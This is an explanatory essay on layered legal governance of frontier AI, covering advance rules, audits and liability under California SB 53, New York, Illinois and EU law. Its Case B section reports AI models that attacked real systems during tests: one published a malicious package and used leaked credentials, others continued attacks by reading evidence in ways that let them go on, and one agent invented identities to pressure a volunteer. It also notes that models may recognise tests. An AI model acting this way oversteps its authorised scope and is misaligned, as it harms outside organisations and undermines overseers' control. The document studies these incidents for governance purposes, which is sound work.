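# Layered governance of frontier AI: advance rules, audits, liability and insurance

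## Four legal tools and the problem of unforeseen harm

Layered governance applies several legal tools to one hazard, so that each tool covers some of what the others miss. In road traffic, for example, drivers need licences, inspectors check brakes, courts can order careless drivers to compensate the people they injure, and insurers usually pay that compensation. The same four tools (advance rules, audits, liability and insurance) are the main candidates for governing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that develop them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Cars have been killing people in much the same ways for over a century, but the worst harms from frontier AI may be of kinds that nobody has yet described, and it isn't clear that tools that work for road traffic will work for them.

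"Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so legislators have had to set numerical thresholds. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which train such models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California's Department of Technology must reconsider these definitions annually because the most capable models keep changing.

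### What each tool requires someone to know

An advance rule is a legal requirement that applies before any harm occurs, such as a duty to obtain a licence, write a safety plan or report information. Lawyers often call it an ex ante rule. In an audit, someone outside a company checks its systems, practices or claims against stated criteria. Liability is the duty to pay for harm one has caused. Insurance is a contract under which a company pays a regular premium and the insurer covers part of its losses.

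| Tool | When it acts | Who decides | What that person must know at that moment | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance rule | Before harm | A legislature or agency | Which activities are dangerous and which precautions help | The company, in compliance costs; taxpayers, for enforcement |
| Audit | Before release, during use or after an incident | An outside examiner | What to look for and what counts as failing | Usually the company under examination |
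| Liability | After harm | A judge or jury | Who caused the harm; often also whether the company took enough care | The company, as far as its assets go; beyond that, the victim |
| Insurance | Contract before harm, payment after | An insurer | How likely losses are and how large | Policyholders, through premiums; the insurer, up to the policy's limit |

Legislators drafting rules, auditors choosing tests and insurers setting prices all make decisions before harm occurs, so they need some idea of what it might be. A court decides liability afterwards, when the harm is known. This is the main advantage of liability when nobody can list the dangers beforehand, but how much of that advantage remains depends on which kind of liability applies.

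A defendant is liable for negligence only if they took less care than a reasonable person would have. A shopkeeper who leaves spilled oil on the floor all afternoon is negligent towards a customer who slips on it, but one who mops it up at once and puts out a sign probably isn't, even if somebody still slips. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that everyone owes this duty of care by default to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk, so American negligence law already covers AI developers without any new statute. The foreseeability requirement takes away part of the court's advantage of hindsight, because the judge knows what happened but has to ask what the company could have anticipated beforehand.

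Strict liability makes people liable for harm they cause, however much care they took. Its textbook examples are storing explosives in a town and keeping wild animals. In September 2026 Jack Nelson, security chief and deputy general counsel at the software company Ivanti, used a tiger to explain who should be responsible when AI models hack into companies. He said an owner who put no lock on the cage is responsible for what the tiger does (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). The comparison is apt, but blaming the owner for the missing lock is a negligence argument. Under strict liability, the owner of an escaped tiger is liable for the bite whether or not there was a lock. It is unsettled which rule a court would apply to a frontier model, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous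 activities.

Either rule deters less when the defendant is judgment-proof, meaning that it owns too little to pay for the harm it may cause. Suppose a welder with $50,000 works beside a building worth $5 million, and there is a 1% chance that his sparks burn it down. The expected loss is $50,000, but the welder's expected payment is only $500. Hiring someone to watch for fire for $2,000 would be worthwhile for the neighbourhood, but it would cost the welder more than he could expect to save. Frontier developers have far more money, but the same arithmetic applies to any harm that exceeds the company's assets.

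Insurance can supply the missing money, but it risks creating moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. For example, a cyclist with full theft cover may stop using a second lock.

### Three things people mean by "unforeseeable"

Courts typically deny compensation for injuries they consider unforeseeable, but van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable". They note that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because making the defendant pay would seem unfair. Part of the problem is that "unforeseeable" covers at least three different states of ignorance.

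A hazard can be known even when its likelihood and severity are uncertain. A landlord knows that pipes can burst, but not whether his will burst this winter or how much damage the water would do.

Suppose a house burns down because sunlight passed through a goldfish bowl and set fire to the curtains. House fires are among the best-understood kinds of harm, and the family may have had smoke alarms and fire insurance, but nobody foresaw that a fire could start this way.

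In January 1896, weeks after Wilhelm Röntgen announced the discovery of X-rays, people were already photographing the bones of living hands. Nobody had yet thought of radiation injury as a possible harm, so estimating risks more carefully would not have helped them anticipate it.

These problems need different remedies. Better data will help the landlord. The family needs precautions that work whatever starts the fire, and the early radiographers needed a way to detect kinds of damage they had not thought to look for. Each problem has a counterpart in frontier AI, and these counterparts, Cases A, B and C, are a reasonable test of any legal tool.

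### Case A: a known type of attack, with unknown odds

It is foreseeable that a criminal will use a frontier model to carry out a familiar type of cyberattack, such as stealing a company's customer records. In November 2025, as Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune*, Anthropic announced that it had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run predominantly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations, scams and fraud.

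No one yet knows how often such attacks will succeed, how much they will cost, or how many of them the criminal could have managed without the model. The last question matters in court because a victim must show that the developer's conduct contributed to the injury. Judges also tend not to hold a defendant responsible for a third party's misuse if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Developers will struggle to argue that they could not have foreseen such misuse, because many of them have publicly warned of it.

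Statutes cover even a hazard this well known only in part. SB 53 limits "catastrophic risk" to a "foreseeable and material" risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. This definition covers a billion-dollar attack that the model conducts by itself, but not an ordinary data theft directed by a criminal.

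### Case B: a known kind of harm, by an unexpected route

Case B really happened. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that the company then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. A scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

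The fullest account is Anthropic's September 9 assessment, which covers four incidents, seven runs and four models. The incidents all occurred in "capture-the-flag" exercises built by an outside partner, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and must break into a target machine to retrieve hidden information. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. No prompt specified which systems were in scope. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the released versions' safeguards against hacking.

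Claude Opus 4.7's fictional target shared its name with a real company. In four runs the model recognised the company as real, assumed it was part of the exercise, and attacked it, reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and published it on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. To open an account, it needed an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried to find money for the number, failed, and found a disposable email service instead. The package was online for less than an hour, but fifteen real systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. An early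 version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

In July Anthropic described the affair as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (roughly, a failure in the models' own dispositions). On this view, the models had acted sensibly on false information. The company withdrew that reading in September. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with edited evidence. Stronger signs of a real target made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, since it continued the attack in most re-runs. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so as to justify continuing, and to recklessness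 in pursuit of the task. It found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic is assessing its own products, and it had already revised its assessment once within six weeks. METR, an independent evaluator, has an agreement to investigate.

Whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes it. Breaking into computers is among the most familiar harms in the field, and in 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues described a hypothetical computer worm that escapes from a developer's test environment during an assessment of a model's capabilities. Anthropic had also seen milder versions of both faults in earlier models. The general harm had been foreseen, but the particular route had not. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents, because the testing had never included a cybersecurity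 exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its intended scope.

The training of Mythos 5 shows how awkward this could be for a court judging reasonable care. Anthropic had prepared some training exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It left them out of the final version, partly on weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and because employees found the version without them more usable. The company now calls this a mistake made on imperfect information, but a plaintiff's lawyer would say it dropped a precaution it had already prepared. The trial consultant Monroy writes in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may well treat unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. That argument is harder to make in criminal law, because the main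 American hacking statute requires acting knowingly or intentionally, and a former Justice Department official told Tucker that an AI agent's intentions would be hard to attribute to the company. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI already faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks.

Whatever the courts decide about the summer of 2026, the next such incident will be easier to foresee. After the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised companies that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". Once somebody publishes an unexpected route, others can foresee it, and Case B starts turning into Case A. That makes disclosure valuable. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but these involve death or injury, harm on the catastrophic scale, or a model that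 deceives its developer to subvert its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. On the published facts, none of the four incidents appears to qualify, so disclosure seems to have been voluntary under the statute.

A British incident from the same weeks is easy to confuse with these but is not part of Case B. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. One agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer to approve malicious code. In this incident, however, the testers had deliberately switched on internet access, as AISI's *Incident Report* explains, and had not expected such severe behaviour.

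### Case C: a harm that nobody has named

Case C is a harm caused by a frontier model that no statute, contract or safety test mentions, because nobody has thought of it. It has to stay hypothetical, since once someone writes down a concrete example, a legislator can add it to a list and an auditor can test for it. Bioweapons, election interference and loss of control over AI systems are all frightening, but they are not examples of Case C because people have already thought of them.

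Unforeseen harm can still be described by what existing definitions leave out. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it is foreseeable and the incident fits one of the three headings above. A policy proposal from Anthropic repeats the phrase "foreseeable and material" and also works from a list of categories. Such lists are somewhat flexible, since a wholly new kind of harm might still come about through a model evading control, and so fall under a heading written with something else in mind. A harm that builds up through millions of small, individually innocent interactions would not be covered, because the statute requires a single incident. Legislators have decent reasons for drafting this way. A company can't write a plan for a danger it can't describe, and a law that punished it for failing to do so would give it little idea of what to change.

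### Why the size of the harm matters

This kind of ignorance is normal with new technology, and experience usually corrects it. Something goes wrong, a court or regulator works out why, and the rules improve. Case B followed this pattern, and the harm was tolerable. A few organisations had to clean up systems, and Anthropic, which called the incidents "valuable warning shots", added real-time monitors, new tests and stricter requirements for its testing partners.

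The method works only if mistakes are frequent enough to learn from and small enough to survive. If a type of catastrophe has a 1% chance of occurring in any year, there is about a 90% chance that a decade will pass without one. If the annual chance is 0.1%, that figure rises to about 99%. A decade without a catastrophe therefore does little to distinguish the two risks, although one is ten times as large as the other, and better evidence may not come until the catastrophe happens.

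Courts learn slowly even from ordinary accidents. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that several years, sometimes decades, can separate a claim from a final judgment, and that most viable claims settle before a judge rules on the law. When the harm is very large, the company's assets also limit the damages it can pay. Money can't undo irreversible harm, such as thousands of deaths, so there is a case for prevention even when the company could afford to pay.

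*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so fast that a government that acts early may entrench ineffective rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The paper proposes making companies produce evidence about risks now and having public bodies check it, which is also the idea behind SB 53. This approach suits Case A, where incidents are common and mostly small, and it would help with Case B by revealing near misses sooner. In Case C, it is hard to know what evidence to ask for.

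## Advance rules: requirements set before anything goes wrong

Legislators can write an advance rule for a hazard they barely understand if they leave the difficult decisions to someone else. The main types of rule leave different decisions open, so what the rule-maker has to know depends on the type.

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a company's work at which they intervene: planning, acting or output. For example, a government that wants to prevent food poisoning from chicken could order every processing plant to chill carcasses to a set temperature within a set number of hours. To write this kind of prescriptive rule, which Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based, the government must know a precaution that works in nearly every plant. It could instead set a performance standard that caps the salmonella in the finished product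 and lets each plant decide how to stay under the cap. The government then doesn't need to know about chilling, but someone must be able to measure salmonella and judge how much is too much.

The third option is to make each plant study its own production line, identify the points where it can control contamination, set limits there and keep records of whether it meets them. The US Department of Agriculture adopted this approach in 1996, partly because its inspectors had traditionally relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, which was a bad way to detect microbes. Coglianese and Lazer call it management-based regulation. Officials need to know what competent planning looks like to regulate this way, but not what each plan will say.

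A licensing rule makes an activity illegal until an official approves it. The official may ask for particular equipment, test results or a plan, but has to decide at one moment, on the evidence then available. Drug regulators base this decision on clinical trials. None of the frontier AI laws described below requires a licence to release a model. New York came closest. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

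The legal economist Louis Kaplow drew a different distinction in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), based on when a law gets its content. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because the legislature has decided in advance how fast drivers may go. A ban on driving at excessive speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was excessive on that road in that weather. Rules take more work to write but less to apply, so they are worth writing when the same situation comes up thousands of times. Frontier AI has few developers and its situations rarely repeat, which favours standards. But a court may settle what a standard means only after something has gone wrong, which is a serious drawback when the harm is irreversible.

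### Why ignorance favours plans, and what this costs

According to Coglianese and Lazer, prescriptive rules suit industries whose firms work in similar ways with stable technology, and performance standards suit harms that officials can measure cheaply. The case for management-based regulation is strongest when neither condition holds. Neither holds for frontier AI, because its methods change within months and regulators can't wait for catastrophes to measure how often a company causes them. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute comparison of three state laws, John Bailey similarly concludes that mandatory transparency is the right place to start when technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

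The harms in the older examples, however, were better understood than those of frontier AI. Coglianese and Lazer assume that the government broadly understands what it wants to achieve, even if it can't measure it. After an accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators made firms analyse what could go wrong in each of their processes. But Congress had told the regulators to start with a list of chemicals that were toxic, flammable, reactive or explosive. Such an analysis can uncover an unexpected route to a known harm, as in Case B, but there is less reason to expect it to uncover a kind of harm that nobody has named.

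Management-based rules are also hard to enforce. Companies know more than officials about their own risks, but they may have no reason to use that knowledge for the public's benefit. Massachusetts, for example, requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but they can keep the plans secret and don't have to follow them. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

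Even when the law makes a company follow its plan, the company itself wrote the standard it is judged by. A cautious company lawyer will recommend a vague promise that is almost impossible to break, such as to "evaluate cyber risks before release", over a specific one that the company could easily break, such as to withhold any model that completes a particular set of hacking exercises.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

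California's first attempt, a 2024 bill called SB 1047, was more demanding. It would have required developers to write safety plans for "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes that caused mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that the bill would also have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid such harms, and let the state's attorney general seek damages from those who didn't. *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, an alert from the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes the bill as imposing strict liability, but a duty of reasonable care is a negligence standard.

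Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, called for an approach based on evidence about how AI systems were developing, and convened an expert group. The group's *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended the "trust but verify" approach behind SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's liability for harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it also omits mandatory testing and the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, which critics had called technically infeasible and an obstacle to open-source development. Legislators also removed the attorney general's power to write further rules. The Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but the legislature has to enact them. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish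 Line*, reported that industry lobbying had weakened the law.

The loss of the liability provisions mattered less than it might seem, because SB 53 expressly leaves duties under other laws in place, and victims can still sue for negligence. The lost provisions would have created a statutory duty written for frontier AI and let a public official claim damages under it.

### What the laws now require

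California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the statute in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, lists ten topics that a large frontier developer must address in a published "frontier AI framework". They include how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects the model's weights (the numerical parameters that a thief would need to run a copy). The company must follow the framework, review it yearly, and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its own internal use of models, normally every three months.

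Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* points out that much of this codifies what the major companies already claimed to do. But a company that quietly breaks its own promises now also breaks the law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report on each model and report serious incidents, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has almost no revenue would therefore face no fine under that clause.

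New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025. As IAPP's *The New Frontier* recounts, Governor Kathy Hochul approved it on condition that the legislature amend it, and the March 2026 amendment brought it close to California's law. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the main remaining differences are that New York requires incident reports sooner, requires large developers to register and sets higher fines for repeat violations.

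Illinois followed in July 2026. It was the first state to require an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, an outside examiner with no financial interest in the company must assess whether the company has "substantially complied" with the Act. The examiner may see unredacted documents, though the company can forbid copying or note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the examiner's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit tests compliance with the Act, so a company that faithfully follows a mediocre framework could pass.

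| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Training threshold (operations) | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25, which the developer can contest |
| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
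| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

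The European Union's AI Act imposes special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets the threshold, but may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by simulating attacks, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the model secure. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) lists the four risks the code concentrates on: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents.

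Despite their differences, these are all largely management-based laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. The main disagreement is over how to check compliance. American food inspectors can examine a plant's records and take their own samples, but SB 53 provides no equivalent powers. The advocacy group ARI complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues' Carnegie study of the law's implementation is more hopeful, but it also finds that California needs more capable outside evaluators. It describes basic choices that the state still has to make, including which companies to cover and how detailed a framework must be. If officials accept vague frameworks,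 the duty to follow them will have little effect.

### Regulating the company, the model or the use

A law also needs a way to decide whom it covers. One option is to count the operations used to train a model, though the Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for doing so. In 2023 the Biden administration set a threshold of 10^26 operations, which was meant for a handful of systems and which no model on the market had reached. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first to pass it. The research group Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

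The threshold can also miss dangerous models. In September 2024, about two weeks before the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it could beat many frontier models at coding. Such models also perform better when given more computing power to think about each question, which a count of training operations leaves out. Even the count is debatable, because it is unclear whether repeated work should count twice when a training run crashes and engineers restart it from an earlier point.

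Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies, chosen by a measure such as annual spending on AI research. They compare this to financial regulation, where products also change too fast for product-by-product rules. The rules would apply to only five to ten American firms. Supervising a whole company can also cover activities that aren't tied to any one model, such as protecting research secrets or watching for sabotage by insiders.

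The main alternative is to regulate the uses of AI, in hospitals or banks for example. Such rules would not have applied in Case B, where the break-ins happened while a developer was testing its own models, but a rule for the developer could have.

But spending is also only a proxy for danger. A small company can cheaply train a model to imitate a larger one, and SB 53's preamble acknowledges that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future. The Center for Data Innovation would prefer a federal body to define frontier models by their capabilities and keep the definition current. Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate this proposal and argue that experts don't yet agree on which capabilities or tendencies are dangerous, or how to measure them. Howell (2026) objects more broadly in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that AI is already in use throughout the economy,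 that managing risks in those industries matters as much, and that frontier developers can't be expected to do it alone. Howell is right about many harms, but the objection supports adding rules on use, and Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that supervising developers would be enough.

SB 53 ends up as a compromise. It regulates the company's conduct, but finds the company through its model's training and its revenue.

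### The three cases

Case A, in which a criminal uses a model to steal customer records, would support more demanding rules than these. Such attacks are common enough to measure, so a regulator could cap the share of malicious hacking requests that a model may fulfil in a standard test. Attackers would look for requests the test doesn't cover, and the regulator would have to keep updating it, but that is a familiar problem. The state laws set no such cap, and their frameworks need only address catastrophic risk, which excludes most data theft. Howell's point is also strongest in this case, because a company that secures its customer records is safer whoever the attacker is and whichever model they use.

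The laws come closer to addressing Case B. A Californian framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and this could lead a company to examine its testing arrangements. But no law can make a company foresee every way a test might go wrong. If the framework doesn't require anyone to check that a testing partner's simulation is cut off from the internet, failing to check doesn't breach it. A useful addition would be the food safety requirement that a plant that exceeds one of its own limits must find and remove the cause and take steps to prevent a recurrence. SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it responds to critical safety incidents, which the statute defines narrowly.

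In Case C a framework can help only by accident. For example, a company that limits a model's access to outside systems because it fears cyberattacks may also prevent some other harm that nobody has thought of. The European code goes slightly further by telling signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names. That is worth doing, but an official would find it hard to prove that a company had searched badly for something unknown.

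### Reporting what nobody predicted

Incident reporting can catch more unforeseen harms than the other advance rules because it depends less on prediction. Someone only has to notice that something has gone wrong. Within months of Röntgen announcing his discovery of X-rays, people who worked with them were suffering skin burns and hair loss. If a law in 1896 had required them to report every unexplained injury, officials could have spotted the pattern without understanding radiation. But they would have missed the cancers, which took years to appear.

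Which incidents a developer must report depends on what triggers the duty. In California, a developer must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. This clause doesn't require the harm to be foreseeable or to have fifty victims, so it would cover a single death even if nobody had imagined how it could happen. If a model injured people in some new way while remaining under control, however, the developer would probably have to report it only if the harm came from a "catastrophic risk", and the definition of that term requires foreseeability. The EU defines a serious incident mainly by its results, including death, serious damage to health and serious harm to property or the environment. This definition suits Case C better because it doesn't specify how the model must have caused those results.

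Both approaches can still overlook near misses, which give warning with the least harm. A legislature could require developers to report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's system, which would have covered all four of Anthropic's incidents. A wider duty to report anything unexpected would cover more of Case C, but it would also overwhelm officials with trivial reports, such as one about an AI agent emailing the wrong person. Singer and colleagues list how to sort incident reports among the choices California still has to make, and they want the state to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

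Another weakness is that California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't search its records has little to report. Anthropic, for example, didn't find its January incident until August. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, but, as Case B showed, victims may not notice an intrusion into their own systems.

Employees may notice more. SB 53 forbids retaliation against those who warn the authorities, but it only protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. They must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it, is creating a specific and substantial danger. An engineer elsewhere in the company who sees something strange but can't say what harm it might do would have to rely on more general whistleblower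 laws.

Finally, an incident report helps other developers only if they learn what it contains. California exempts these reports from its public records law because they may reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help officials recognise an incident that another state had already seen, but developers might still have to wait for the annual summary to learn about it.

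## Audits: what outside inspection can and cannot find

Under the laws just described, a frontier developer writes its own safety framework and produces most of the evidence about whether it complies. An auditor with access to internal records can see much that the public can't, but what they find depends heavily on the purpose of the audit.

### Checking, testing and searching

People who audit AI companies do three kinds of inspection, often without distinguishing them. In a restaurant kitchen, for example, one inspector might read the log to see whether the cooks recorded the fridge temperature every morning, as the restaurant's own plan requires. Another might swab the counters for salmonella, and a third might spend a day watching for anything that looks wrong.

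The annual audit that Illinois will require is mostly a check of records, and takes access to documents more than expertise in AI. In a more demanding audit, the examiner checks whether the company's claims are true. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a survey about the model's use as a "no". METR also thought that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests, supported it, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. An examiner who checked only whether Anthropic had published a risk report would have missed these problems.

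Testing a model against a list of known dangers is the equivalent of the swab. It suits Case A, because an examiner can measure how well a model carries out familiar kinds of cyberattack. But the tests must be hard enough to show the limits of the model's abilities. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to establish those limits. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR concluded that it would need harder tasks to find the limits by testing alone.

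Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful in one of every 10,000 runs, 1,000 test runs have about a 10% chance of revealing it, while a million uses would produce it about a hundred times. The model may also behave better when it recognises a test. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

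Open-ended searching starts without a list. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In a similar exercise at OpenAI, reported in October, a METR employee worked with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to METR, the attackers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. They knew their goal and were free to invent ways of reaching it, so this kind of search suits Case B well, where a known harm comes about in an unexpected way.

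Only open-ended searching can find the problems in Case C, since nobody can test for a danger that isn't on the list or check compliance with a promise that nobody thought to make. The searcher has no specific target and can only study what models and companies actually do and follow up on anything odd. The British incident described earlier shows that this can work. AISI was measuring how well Mythos 5 could hack when it came across the model's unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Recording only whether the model had captured the hidden data would not have revealed those actions.

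An open-ended search can find only harms that the auditor recognises, and a harm that takes years to appear may leave nothing to notice. The search also has no obvious stopping point. An auditor who runs twenty predefined tests can report twenty results, but one who searches for three weeks and finds nothing can't easily say how much that shows. This makes open-ended searching hard to write into a statute, and a company that wants a certificate has little reason to pay for it.

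### How much an auditor can conclude

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) is the most detailed attempt to grade audits by the confidence they justify. Brundage, who led the work, is a former OpenAI policy researcher and now runs the auditing institute AVERI. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with the auditor seeing more and taking less on trust at each higher level.

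| Level | Access | What the auditor can conclude | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice; the auditor relies heavily on information the company provides | Mainly whether claims about a particular system hold up | All frontier AI, as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Whether the company as a whole is managing its risks | The companies closest to the state of the art, as a near-term goal |
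| AAL-3 | Deeper again, across the company's systems and processes | Similar conclusions, resting on fewer untested assumptions | Nobody yet; leading companies should run pilots |
| AAL-4 | Enough to test whether the company is deceiving the auditor | That no deception large enough to matter has taken place | Nobody yet; pilots should follow those for AAL-3 |

Suppose a company says it monitors every AI agent its staff use. An auditor with little access can read a description of the monitoring system and perhaps try it out. With more access, the auditor can interview the engineers and compare the logs with records of computing use. Ruling out deception is much harder, because the auditor would have to show that nobody had doctored the logs and that no unmonitored agents were running elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues say neither of the top two levels is technically or organisationally feasible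 yet.

Until that changes, every audit of a frontier developer depends to some extent on the developer's honesty. This matters a great deal if a company has a commercial reason to hide what it knows, but less if the main danger is that an honest company has overlooked something, as in Case B.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, including models that only employees use. An audit confined to released products would have missed Case B, since those break-ins happened during testing. The proposed audits would also cover harms from "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI, which SB 53's single-incident definition leaves out. The proposal still relies on a list of risks, but Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to choose their own measures and to change the scope of their work as problems emerge. For Case C, that freedom is probably more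 useful than any category on the list.

Giving an outside auditor access can help uncover incidents before the auditor has read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company came across the transcripts containing the fourth Case B incident, which its first search had missed, while assembling material to share with METR.

### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

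Better access does not help if auditors would rather not report what they find. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the government required polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The plants chose and paid the auditors, so an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants, run with the state regulator. About half the plants kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant could neither pick a lenient auditor nor withhold payment. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, the randomly assigned auditors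 also earned more if their readings were accurate.

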